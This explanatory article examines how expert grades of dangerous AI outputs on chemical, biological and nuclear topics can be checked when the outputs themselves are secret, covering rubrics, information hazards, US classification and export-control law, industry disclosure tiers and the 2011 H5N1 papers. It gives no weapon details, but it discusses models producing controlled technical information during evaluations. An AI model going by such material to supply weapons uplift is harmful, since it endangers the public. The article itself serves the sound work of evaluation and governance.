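# Who may re-grade a dangerous AI output when the evidence is secret

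## What does it mean to re-grade a dangerous AI output?

Companies that build large AI models, and a few government institutes, test whether those models could help someone make a weapon. In much of this testing, an expert in a relevant field such as virology or chemistry grades the model's output, which means reading it and scoring it against a rubric, a written scale that describes what each score means. Developers use the grades to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, and a government might use them to argue that a developer has broken a promise or a law. Very few people may read the outputs, because the text could help an attacker and because secrecy and export laws sometimes forbid sharing it. Everyone else has to interpret the grade without reading the output.

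In an invented case, a tester asks a model a question about a weapon, and the model answers at length. Three experts read the answer in a secure room and score it separately, from 0 (no help) to 4 (help that only a handful of people in the world could give). Under the rule in force, an answer is dangerous if its average score reaches 3. The experts give it 3, 3 and 4, and all three call it dangerous. The developer disagrees, saying that a patient reader could find all of this in a university library, but nobody outside the dispute has seen the answer.

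### Four ways to check the grade

An outsider who asks for the grade to be "checked" could be asking for any of four things.

One way to re-grade an output is to recompute the score by applying the rule to the recorded grades again. The average of 3, 3 and 4 is about 3.3, which is above 3, so the verdict follows from the grades. Recomputing catches arithmetic errors, a missing score or a misapplied rule. It requires only the three grades and the rule, so nobody has to read the answer. It cannot detect that an expert misunderstood what the model wrote.

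Re-grading a dangerous AI output means having new graders score the same output without knowing the first score. They need the full answer and the rubric. The first score is withheld because a grader who knows that three colleagues settled on 3 or 4 may drift towards the same number. A second look is therefore not always a re-grading. In the study behind OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), one outside expert scored each response, a second confirmed the score and an automated grader checked it again. The graders did not know whether a participant had used the AI model or only the internet. That blinding is useful, but it doesn't prevent the bias that can arise when a person confirms a score they can already see.

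Replication is broader than re-grading because the checker runs the whole test again, obtains new outputs and has experts grade those. A model rarely gives the same answer twice, so a replication gives some evidence of what the model tends to produce but little evidence of whether the three experts graded that one answer correctly. It also requires more access, since the checker needs the original question and the right version of the model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a recent model from the AI developer Anthropic, records that expert testers generally worked with an earlier snapshot that lacked the usual safeguards. Someone who repeated such a test on the public version might get refusals and learn little about the original finding. A successful replication also creates new dangerous text that somebody must read.

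The last option is to dispute the rule. The developer could accept every score and still argue that the threshold should be 4, or that the experts should have compared the answer with a good library rather than a quick web search. To make either argument, the developer needs to read the rule but not the output.

| Check | What the checker needs | Must someone read the output? | What it can reveal |
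|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | Recorded grades, rule | No | Errors in arithmetic or in applying the rule |
| Re-grading | The output, rubric, new graders | Yes | Whether other experts judge the same text alike |
| Replicating | The question, the model, rubric, graders | Yes, the new outputs | Whether the model produces such answers again |
| Disputing the rule | The rule and the reasons for it | No | Whether "dangerous" has a sensible definition |

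Ordinary science has names for two of these. In the US National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and steps, which is close to recomputing. Replicability means getting consistent results from separate studies of the same question. The Computing Community Consortium (2019) noted in its summary that replicability involves collecting new data and that the definition of reproducibility is mainly about computation. Re-grading fits neither term well, because it uses the same data but repeats an expert's judgement, which code can't rerun.

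The two checks that require no reading often fail because ordinary details are missing. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the published biological-risk tests of eight AI developers and found many of them too thinly described to interpret. One of their examples is Anthropic's trial of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. People with only the internet scored 25% on the task, and Anthropic set one threshold of concern at five times the baseline, which is 125%. The scale may run past 100%, but Anthropic had not published its range, a detail that would not help anyone build a weapon. Without it, a reader could neither recompute the result nor argue sensibly about the threshold.

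Reviewing a published report is a looser activity that people may mistake for re-grading. For example, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological findings, agrees with Anthropic's main conclusion on the public evidence but objects that the conclusion relies on the subjective grades of a few experts. The reviewers could test whether the conclusion followed from the grades, but they had no way to test the grades themselves.

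### What goes into a grade of "dangerous"

Re-grading would be simple if danger were one property of a text, like its length. It has at least four parts:

- Accuracy: whether the statements in the answer are true and the steps would work.
- Completeness: whether the answer leaves out something the user would need, including the practical details that specialists seldom write down.
- Novelty: whether the answer goes beyond what public sources already contain.
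- Uplift: how much the answer adds to what a particular person could do with other available means.

In the invented case, the experts and the developer may well agree that the answer is accurate and fairly complete. They disagree about novelty and uplift. The developer's point about the library is about novelty, and an expert could grant it and still reply that a beginner would never have picked the right five papers out of thousands. An outsider can't tell from the verdict "dangerous" alone which of these points is in dispute.

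The parts also call for different kinds of knowledge. Graders can compare accuracy with established facts and completeness with a list of necessary items. Novelty depends on how widely the grader has read. A specialist who knows an obscure paper from the 1970s will recognize information that a colleague thinks is new. Uplift is the hardest to grade, since the grader has to imagine a person, guess what that person could have managed alone, and estimate how much the output adds. Graders will probably agree most on accuracy, then completeness, then novelty, and least on uplift. Research on AI graders offers some support for this. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that, for outputs about violence and extremism, AI graders agreed more reliably on well-defined criteria than on subjective ones. Human experts may behave differently.

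Graders can differ widely even on accuracy. Under OpenAI's rubric, a response that missed an early step got no credit for the more advanced steps in the same category, because the early failure would have prevented later success. This is a sensible way to score a procedure, but two graders who disagree about a single early step can reach very different totals.

OpenAI's study of GPT-4 is old for this field, but it shows how accuracy, completeness and novelty can be scored separately. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. Experts graded their responses from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, the study's nearest equivalent to novelty. With the model, mean accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, while mean completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41.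 Innovation was low in every group. None of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI also suspected that some of the gain in completeness arose because language models write down every detail, whereas a person using a search engine may find a detail and not record it.

In that design, the researchers measured uplift as the difference between two groups of people, so no grader had to estimate it. A panel that reads a single answer has no second group to compare, so its uplift score is a prediction, based on experience, of how much the answer would help a person nobody has observed.

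Anthropic asks its experts for such forecasts. They score uplift from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). They score feasibility, meaning how well the plan would hold together from start to finish, on a separate scale from 0 to 3. A plan that anyone could copy from a textbook might deserve a 3 for feasibility and a 0 for uplift. For Mythos 5.1, the experts rated the scenarios as largely feasible overall, but the three chemists disagreed on uplift. Two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to level 3 on the rubric. The third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0.

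This split may not be a disagreement between graders, because each expert rated scenarios they had developed themselves with the model. The third chemist may have judged by a harsher standard or had a worse conversation. A re-grading, in which the experts swap transcripts with the scores removed, would separate the two explanations.

The grade also depends on which user the graders have in mind. Anthropic's policy contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it can stand in for one of the few specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, as a precaution, but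 judges that it falls short of CB-2. So graders can be right to call an output dangerous if they have a student in mind, but not if they have a specialist in mind. A flawed answer, however, may be more useful to a specialist, who can repair it. Anthropic's testers saw that people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried the errors forward.

Graders can also differ in strictness, even when they broadly agree on which outputs are worse. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI grader with three human experts. The AI ranked outputs in a broadly similar order but scored them higher. That may not matter much for ranking models, but it can determine the outcome under a rule with a fixed threshold of 3. How much agreement beyond chance to expect from a small panel is a separate statistical question.

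### Why more readers are a problem

The danger of letting people read such an answer is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom left out false information as a separate and more obvious source of harm.

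An information hazard in this sense must be true, so a wrong answer from the model doesn't qualify, and there may be little reason to lock it away. But only an expert who has read the answer can tell whether it is wrong, so the people in charge have to guard it as if it were accurate until it has been checked. The grade is then sensitive too, because an attacker who sees a high accuracy score attached to an identifiable answer learns that the answer can be trusted.

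Bostrom separated several ways in which information can do damage, and three of them matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility, even one already in the open literature, because this shortens an attacker's search through an enormous number of options. Attention hazards weaken the developer's argument in the invented case. Even if everything in the answer is in the library, a model that picks out the right pages can add to the risk, as can a public quarrel over which pages they were. But Bostrom also observed that an adversary who notices an effort to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

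Checking the experts' judgement means letting more people read the answer, and each new reader might leak, lose or misuse it. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) faced this conflict in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, which sets out draft disclosure rules for a biosecurity centre at RAND, a US research organisation. They focused on any "information hazard of concern", which someone could misapply with little or no modification to pose a significant threat. When research with major disclosure risks still goes ahead, they recommended sharing the results only with selected people who need to know them. They also wanted an independent group of experts to give a second opinion in hard cases, which would add readers for the material they most wanted to restrict. One expert they consulted warned that information is very hard to control once a government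 has it, even on a need-to-know basis.

The conflict justifies only some of the secrecy around grading. Ho and Berg accepted that developers have good reason to withhold some material, but they listed omitted details that seemed unlikely to help an attacker: the range of possible scores, how testers drew out a model's abilities, and who the testers were. The rubric and task list that OpenAI withheld in 2024 are a harder case, because a detailed rubric for a dangerous task is close to a set of correct answers.

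### When a grade supports an accusation

So far, the developer has used the grade to make decisions about its own model. But someone else may use it to claim that the developer, or a state, has crossed a red line. A red line is an agreed limit on what an AI system may do or be used for, with consequences for crossing it. A cautious developer can act on a doubtful grade and lose only time and sales, but an accuser who does so imposes the loss on another party, which has strong reasons to test the grade and to deny it.

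The accused party's word will not settle the matter. Ho and Berg argued that developers have an incentive to test too little for biological risk or to underreport it, since a finding of danger brings extra safety work, so outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute might deserve more trust. They were writing about routine tests, but the incentive grows when penalties are at stake. Accusers also have an interest, since a government in a dispute with a company, or a state that accuses a rival, gains if others believe the charge. Courts, other governments and the public then have to choose between two interested parties without seeing the AI's answer.

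To defend itself, the accused party needs to know which part of the judgement it must rebut. If the red line forbids meaningful help to beginners, proving that the answer was accurate does not establish a breach, and the developer will want to know what the experts assumed a beginner could do without the AI's help. If the agreed limit is vague, whoever wrote the rubric has in effect defined what counts as a breach.

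Unlike most accused parties, the developer has the advantage of owning the model. If it had the question and the exact set-up, it could run the test again and show the new answers to its own experts. But the accuser may refuse to hand over the question, arguing that it is hazardous or would reveal what a government knows about the weapon. The developer in the invented example would then have only three numbers and a rule. It could confirm that the average is 3.3, but it could not point to the library book that contains the same material, because it would not know which passage the experts found dangerous.

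## Which laws limit who may read a dangerous output?

An accuser who refuses to hand over the answer may be obeying the law. In the United States, two bodies of law restrict who may read such technical text. Classification law bars people without a clearance, which is a government's decision to trust a person with secrets up to a given level. Export control law bars people of certain nationalities, even if they work in the same building as people who may read it. A professor with no clearance may therefore be free to read an answer that her foreign research assistant may not. If the question had been about warheads rather than viruses, the law might bar both of them.

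### How an answer becomes a government secret

Most US secrets owe their status to Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. Under the text in the White House's *Classified National Security Information*, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has authority to classify. The President, the Vice President and agency heads have it, and they can delegate it.
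- The US government owns, produced or controls the information, or somebody else produced it for the government.
- The information belongs to a listed category. The list includes weapons systems, scientific matters relating to national security, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.
- The official has reason to expect that disclosure would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

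An answer about making a chemical weapon plainly belongs to a listed category and might do damage. But when a company puts its own question to its own model on its own computers, the government neither owns nor controls the answer, so no official can classify it under the order. If a government laboratory wrote the question or paid for the test, the company arguably produced the answer for the government. Nearly identical answers could therefore differ in legal status depending on who commissioned the test.

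Government contractors and grantees who produce something they believe needs classifying must also protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A panel working under a government contract could therefore wait a month before anyone new was allowed to read the output.

Once an official has classified an answer, a reader needs a clearance at the right level and a need to know, meaning that the reader's task requires the information. A retired weapons chemist with a valid clearance can't check a colleague's scores out of interest. The order requires classifiers to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum. A panel could then circulate its scores and general reasoning while keeping the quoted passages restricted.

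Officials are not supposed to classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to. They also may not classify it to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The order expressly gives nobody a right under the rule about doubt that a judge could review, so an accused developer could not enforce that rule in court.

### Nuclear information can be secret without an owner

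Nuclear weapon information comes under an older and broader rule. Quist (2002), in *Security Classification of Information*, traced it to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, in which Congress kept the Manhattan Project's tight wartime controls and named the protected information Restricted Data. The current definition, in the US government's online regulations (eCFR, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, 2018), covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

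The definition applies no matter who owns the information. If a physicist worked out a feature of a bomb at home, the result would be covered. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because nobody has to mark it as classified first. NASA's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricted data* (1979), describes it as "so classified when originated or by operation of the law".

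New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed to be Restricted Data until the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification rules on it. The director has to consider, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist obtain a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. If significant doubt remains, the director can't classify it. The department also publishes its starting presumptions, which are that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data and that basic science, including biology and medicine, is unclassified.

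Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and only in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, though it need not reveal any details. These requirements are hard to reconcile with the idea that such information is born secret. The rules could mean that an answer on a nuclear topic from a company's model is provisionally secret as soon as the model produces it, or that it isn't Restricted Data until one of those officials signs the decision.

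A cautious company would follow the stricter reading, because the rules apply to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data. They must protect unreviewed material at the highest classification level it might contain and get a government review before making it public. If the company repeated a test that asks an AI nuclear questions, every new answer would need the same protection.

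### Can a model's answer be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that AI output can be born secret because the legal definition depends on the content of the data, not on who or what produced it. Using only public sources would not exempt a model's output, they argue, since the government won a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive* (1979) against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb that was based on public sources. They also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976. By their account, the government classified his work.

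Zhang and Henderson think a developer whose model produced nuclear weapon instructions would very probably face liability. The Act's criminal penalties apply only to people who intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. But the researchers suggest that a developer's own warnings about weapons risks could help show that it had such reason. If they are right, a developer that honestly publishes a grade of "dangerous" may supply evidence against itself.

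They also distinguish a model's answers from the model itself. If a developer releases the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the weights might be Restricted Data as well as the answers. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can filter what it writes, perhaps only the answers would be.

The US Constitution is the main obstacle to limiting who may read a dangerous output. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers text that people create with a language model. It also describes a classification scheme for private AI research as a classic prior restraint, a ban that takes effect before anyone has spoken. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

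Mark and Scher were writing about research rather than test answers, and they consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for new controls. But if courts applied the same legal test to an answer, a judge could hardly decide without relying on someone's grade, because a correct and complete bomb design might meet the test and a confident but muddled one would not.

The dispute predates language models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) devoted a chapter to Restricted Data and printed a history of the "born-classified" concept. The wording of the law on Restricted Data is fairly clear, and it exempts neither private authors nor machines. It is much less clear whether a court would enforce the law against a company over an answer that its model assembled from public sources, and no court appears to have ruled on that.

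Restricted Data is a nuclear category, so it doesn't limit who may read the outputs in most of the tests that virologists and chemists grade. No equivalent US rule makes a privately produced virus recipe secret from the moment it is created.

### When public facts add up to a secret

Officials can sometimes classify a collection of public facts, so the answer could still be classified even if the developer in the invented case is right about the library.

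Under Executive Order 13526, a compilation of unclassified items may be classified if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that the separate items don't, and that addition meets the usual conditions for classification. The nuclear rules go further, since a large number of unclassified pieces may merit classification because of their "selection, arrangement, or completeness". Those are roughly the qualities that a good answer from a language model adds to its sources. The graders' views on completeness and novelty could therefore affect who may legally read the answer, as well as whether it is judged dangerous.

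Compilation also makes it hard to show anyone part of the answer. Under the nuclear rules, a document that is Restricted Data by compilation never carries paragraph-by-paragraph markings, presumably because no single paragraph contains the secret. An official who wants to pick out harmless passages for the developer therefore can't rely on the markings.

The developer might get no reply if it named the library book. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the accuracy or classification of anything in the open literature that they suspect is secret. The rule guards against the attention hazards Bostrom described, but it also prevents the best-informed experts from saying publicly whether the book contains what the model wrote.

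The Pentagon has used similar reasoning to restrict information without classifying it. On 30 July 2026, Amy Henninger, the head of its weapons testing office, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of US vulnerabilities. Readers now need a Common Access Card, a military credential that requires an FBI background check.

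Critics objected that the reports exist to expose faults. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that hiding weapons malfunctions could lead to service members' deaths. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that a 1983 law requires unclassified reports and that a 2011 law requires the government to post them online.

The Pentagon's argument is somewhat persuasive because language models are good at combining scattered facts, but it is weaker for old reports that anyone could have copied while they were public. The withdrawal also makes it harder to judge whether a model's output is new. A model that repeats a passage from one of these reports adds nothing to what the public could read in June 2026, but a grader who searches the web now may not find the passage and may score it as new.

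### Export controls depend on the reader's nationality

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. They also cover "technology", which Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* summarises as information necessary for the development, production or use of controlled items, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Instructions for making a controlled piece of equipment might qualify, but a general essay on viruses would not. Even when information qualifies, a licence is needed only if another part of the regulations requires one for that item and destination.

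Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States is an export, just as sending it abroad is. This deemed-export rule treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting the person look at the technology or discussing it with them counts as a release. If an AI output contains controlled technology, a foreign expert who reads it on a guarded screen has therefore received an export, even without taking notes.

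According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule exempts non-citizens who are permanent residents or "protected individuals", a group that includes refugees. A permanent resident can therefore read export-controlled text without a licence, but can rarely read classified text, because US agencies normally give clearances only to citizens.

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and military equipment, including "technical data", meaning information necessary to design, develop, operate or produce a defence article. *22 C.F.R. § 120.50* contains a similar deemed-export rule. Under ITAR, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a release counts as an export to every country where the recipient holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. A chemist who was born an Iranian citizen and later became a Canadian citizen would count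 as Canadian under the EAR, but as both Iranian and Canadian under ITAR.

Both the EAR and ITAR exempt information that is already public. Under the EAR, unclassified technology is published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on sharing it further, for instance in an open library or on a public website. ITAR's exemption is narrower and depends on particular channels, such as bookshops and public libraries. If the developer is right that the answer only repeats library books, a foreign expert can probably read it. But someone must first compare the answer with the open literature, which is most of the work of grading novelty. The organiser therefore has to settle a disputed part of the grade to decide who may join the panel.

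A Just Security article argues that these exemptions may not always cover a model's answers. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no publication contains, and its reply to one user isn't a publication merely because anyone may use the model. The argument is plausible, but neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on the point when the article appeared.

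The EAR also exempts the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The exemption depends on an intention to publish, so once a researcher or company decides to restrict the results, any technology in them can become subject to the EAR. A scientist who plans to publish a manuscript can therefore send it to foreign journal reviewers without a licence, but a laboratory that keeps a dangerous answer secret to protect the public may need one before a foreign expert can check it.

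Some evidence suggests that models already produce controlled information. Just Security describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in ITAR classification, put straightforward questions to models from four US developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category of defence article. The testers did not build anything to verify the answers, and they kept the categories secret to avoid giving readers a roadmap. Outsiders therefore can't re-grade the specialist's judgements either.

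To run a panel with foreign members, an organiser has to work out whether the answer is controlled, establish each reader's nationality and obtain any necessary licences. Just Security estimates that analysing a single piece of information takes hours of expert work. It also argues that the developer is the most likely "exporter" of what its model writes. Civil liability is strict, so good intentions are no defence. Universities and defence contractors manage similar risks with technology control plans, which log and limit access. A nervous developer may find it easier to choose only Americans. The government can also intervene directly. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from Claude Fable 5 (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

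European export rules depend more on where information is sent than on the reader's nationality. The EU's dual-use rules, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, control the export of listed technology from the EU, including by email, but have no general counterpart to the US deemed-export rule. A Brazilian researcher in Paris could usually read a controlled answer there, although sending it to her in São Paulo might require a licence. UK export law also deals mainly with transfers abroad, but it adds controls within the UK when the person sharing the technology knows of a link to weapons of mass destruction. Separate UK nuclear rules, which can bind private individuals, restrict disclosures about uranium enrichment and make it an offence to intentionally or recklessly endanger the security of nuclear sites or material by disclosing information. These rules are narrower than the US category of Restricted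 Data.

### One answer, four readers

Suppose an organiser wants four experts to re-grade the same answer about a weapon. Dr Reed and Professor Lane are US citizens, but only Dr Reed has a clearance. Dr Costa, a Brazilian citizen, works at an American university on a temporary visa. Dr Shaw, a British citizen, is a government scientist in London with a British clearance. For each set of rules, the table shows who could read the answer if those rules applied to it.

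| Reader | Classified under Executive Order 13526 | Restricted Data | Controlled under the EAR | Controlled under ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Reed, cleared US citizen | Yes, with a need to know | Yes, with the right nuclear clearance and a need to know | Yes | Yes |
| Professor Lane, uncleared US citizen | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dr Costa, Brazilian at a US university | No, short of a rare special authorisation | No | Only with a licence, unless Brazil needs none | Only with State Department approval or an exemption |
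| Dr Shaw, British government expert | Only if the US government shares it with the UK | Only under a nuclear agreement between the governments | Only with a licence, unless the UK needs none | Only with State Department approval or an exemption |

Dr Reed's access is less certain than it looks, because the Department of Energy has its own clearances for Restricted Data, and its staff need the higher one, Q, for anything at the Secret level or above. Professor Lane can read an export-controlled answer if it is unclassified, but she loses access if an official classifies it.

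Dr Shaw may know more about weapons than the other three, but US law does not automatically recognize a British clearance. The US does share nuclear secrets with allies, and has had an agreement with the UK to do so since 1958. But governments decide whether to share them, so a company could not arrange a British second opinion alone.

If none of these rules applied, all four could lawfully read the answer. This could be the case for a biological answer that a company produced for its own purposes and that contained no controlled technology. If all the rules applied, the organiser could count only on people like Dr Reed, and a grade that accused another country of crossing a red line might come entirely from Americans with US government clearance.

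### Who can check that the answer is secret?

Somebody must first decide which column of the table the answer belongs in. For classified information, trained officials do this with a classification guide, which gives detailed instructions on which facts are secret and at what level. A guide specific enough to be useful may have to describe the secrets, so it can itself be classified. Under the nuclear rules in the eCFR, even an unclassified Energy Department guide may go only to people with a need to know. If no guide covers the answer, the question goes to the director of the Office of Classification, who has up to 90 days to make a new ruling. Until then, officials must protect the document at least as Secret Restricted Data.

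Outsiders have few ways to question the result. The starting presumptions are public, so a developer can at least see that basic biology should normally be unclassified. Anyone may propose that the Energy Department declassify something, but the proposal must describe the information, which is difficult for someone who hasn't been allowed to read it. Under both the nuclear rules and the White House's executive order, only people who already have authorised access may bring a formal challenge.

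The accused developer in the invented case may therefore be unable to test the accuser's reason for withholding the answer. If officials declare that the answer is Restricted Data, the developer would need a clearance to read the guide entry they applied and check it against the answer.

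## Who decides what is too dangerous to share when no law does?

Neither classification rules nor export controls cover many of the answers that experts grade, including much of what companies' models write about biology, chemistry and hacking. Whoever holds the text usually decides who may read it.

Under the process that Atanda and colleagues drafted for RAND's biosecurity centre, researchers first assess their own work. They score how likely misuse is and how bad it would be, each from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the two scores into a risk group. A likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 gives intermediate risk, so the team would publish its findings without the methods or sensitive data. At critical risk, the team would not do the research at all. The grid is crude for rare disasters because it puts a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same band. The centre's leaders make every decision,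 even if they consult independent experts. When they decide to withhold findings, they are grading the danger, and outsiders have no way to check that grade.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, withholds material if it appears on a list of topics models should refuse, or if the academics, civil society groups and governments it consults consider the material hazardous. It also keeps the solutions to its private tests from developers, who might otherwise tune their models to pass. A developer that disputed a score could therefore be denied the scoring key to prevent such tuning rather than to keep weapons information secret.

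### Three tiers for biological tests

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is the nearest thing developers have to a common rule. This brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build large AI models, sorts the information from such evaluations into three tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Public | The research question, field of biology, general method, participants' expertise, models tested, harmless or redacted sample tasks, main findings and limitations | Anyone |
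| 2: Trusted networks | Full threat models (who might attack, and how), detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and techniques for improving the model's performance | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators |
| 3: Private | Specific weaknesses in a model, the training data that improved its biology, and private datasets | The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, government or national security bodies that need the information |

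The industry's voluntary rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to share information. Information may go to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will not create a hazard. On this point, the rule is more secretive than the government's classification rule, Executive Order 13526, under which significant doubt counts against classifying.

A dangerous answer would probably belong in Tier 2 or 3, though the tiers don't mention individual answers. The Frontier Model Forum puts tasks that contain hazardous information in those tiers, and it treats a model's tendency to produce such information as a Tier 3 weakness. It allows wider sharing of a weakness once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. That could work well for an answer that exploits a software flaw, because the answer loses much of its value when users install the patch,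 but nobody can patch a biological virus in the same way.

The appropriate tier can also depend on the result. Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to test that claim and the details are less likely to be harmful. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful details private and publish little more than the level of risk. This is sensible when a developer reports on its own model, but awkward when someone else makes the accusation, because the accused developer then gets little detail about the verdict it most needs to answer. The Forum also did not name anyone to decide who counts as trusted.

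### What developers could disclose about their graders

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary 28-item checklist for what a public report should contain. The checklist, called STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"), covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A report earns full, partial or no credit on each item.

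When people grade the answers, a developer earns partial credit by stating the graders' qualifications and any institutional affiliation, outlining their instructions, and reporting whether the grading was blinded and whether agreement was high. For full credit, it must add:

- how many graders there were and how it recruited them
- how many of them graded each answer independently
- how they settled disagreements
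- a statistic for their agreement or, if there were too few questions for one, a description of where they differed.

The developer may omit anything likely to identify a grader, and it may redact the dangerous parts of sample questions and rubrics. It can also withhold other sensitive details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party vouches for them in the report.

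Suppose the accuser in the invented case published these facts about the experts who gave scores of 3, 3 and 4. The number of experts would mean little on its own. The most useful fact would be whether they scored independently, because three separate judgements are much better evidence than one judgement that two colleagues approved. Their qualifications would show whether a virologist had graded a chemistry answer. How they were recruited also matters, because people with the same training or from the same weapons laboratory may agree only because they share a mistaken idea of what a beginner can do.

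The outsider would also want to know which attacker the experts had in mind. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to publish the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI abilities that would matter. The Forum keeps a fully specified threat model in Tier 2, but a short description, such as "a science graduate with a modest budget", would satisfy both groups.

These facts could give an outsider good reason to distrust a grade, but not show that a carefully made grade was right, because the outsider still wouldn't know whether the answer was accurate or whether a library book contained it. STREAM measures only how well a test is reported, so a developer could earn full marks for describing a badly designed one. It also wasn't written for red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model and judge the results, though McCaslin and colleagues expect many of their requirements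 to be useful there too.

Developers have left much that looks harmless out of their model reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria were not met, even partly, by any report. No report included a sample question, though Anthropic, which relied partly on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, could have printed one with the dangerous words redacted.

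Such omissions can change how a result looks. Google compared Gemini's scores only with its earlier models' scores. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, although the experts took a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for a single correct option. When SecureBio required every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have hidden real progress. Neither the experts' scores nor the answer format would have helped anyone make a weapon. These models are now old, and reporting may have improved since.

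### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced the same problem in 2011, when two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, whether the journals should publish the papers.

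The board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, announced this on 20 December 2011 in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The recommendation was not binding, but the journals held the papers back. In January, leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and later extended the pause.

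The editors would consider redaction only if the flu researchers and health officials who needed the full details could still get them. According to the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the government started work on a secure channel for people with suitable credentials and affiliations. When the board met again in March 2012 and asked about progress, officials said they were still looking for a workable mechanism.

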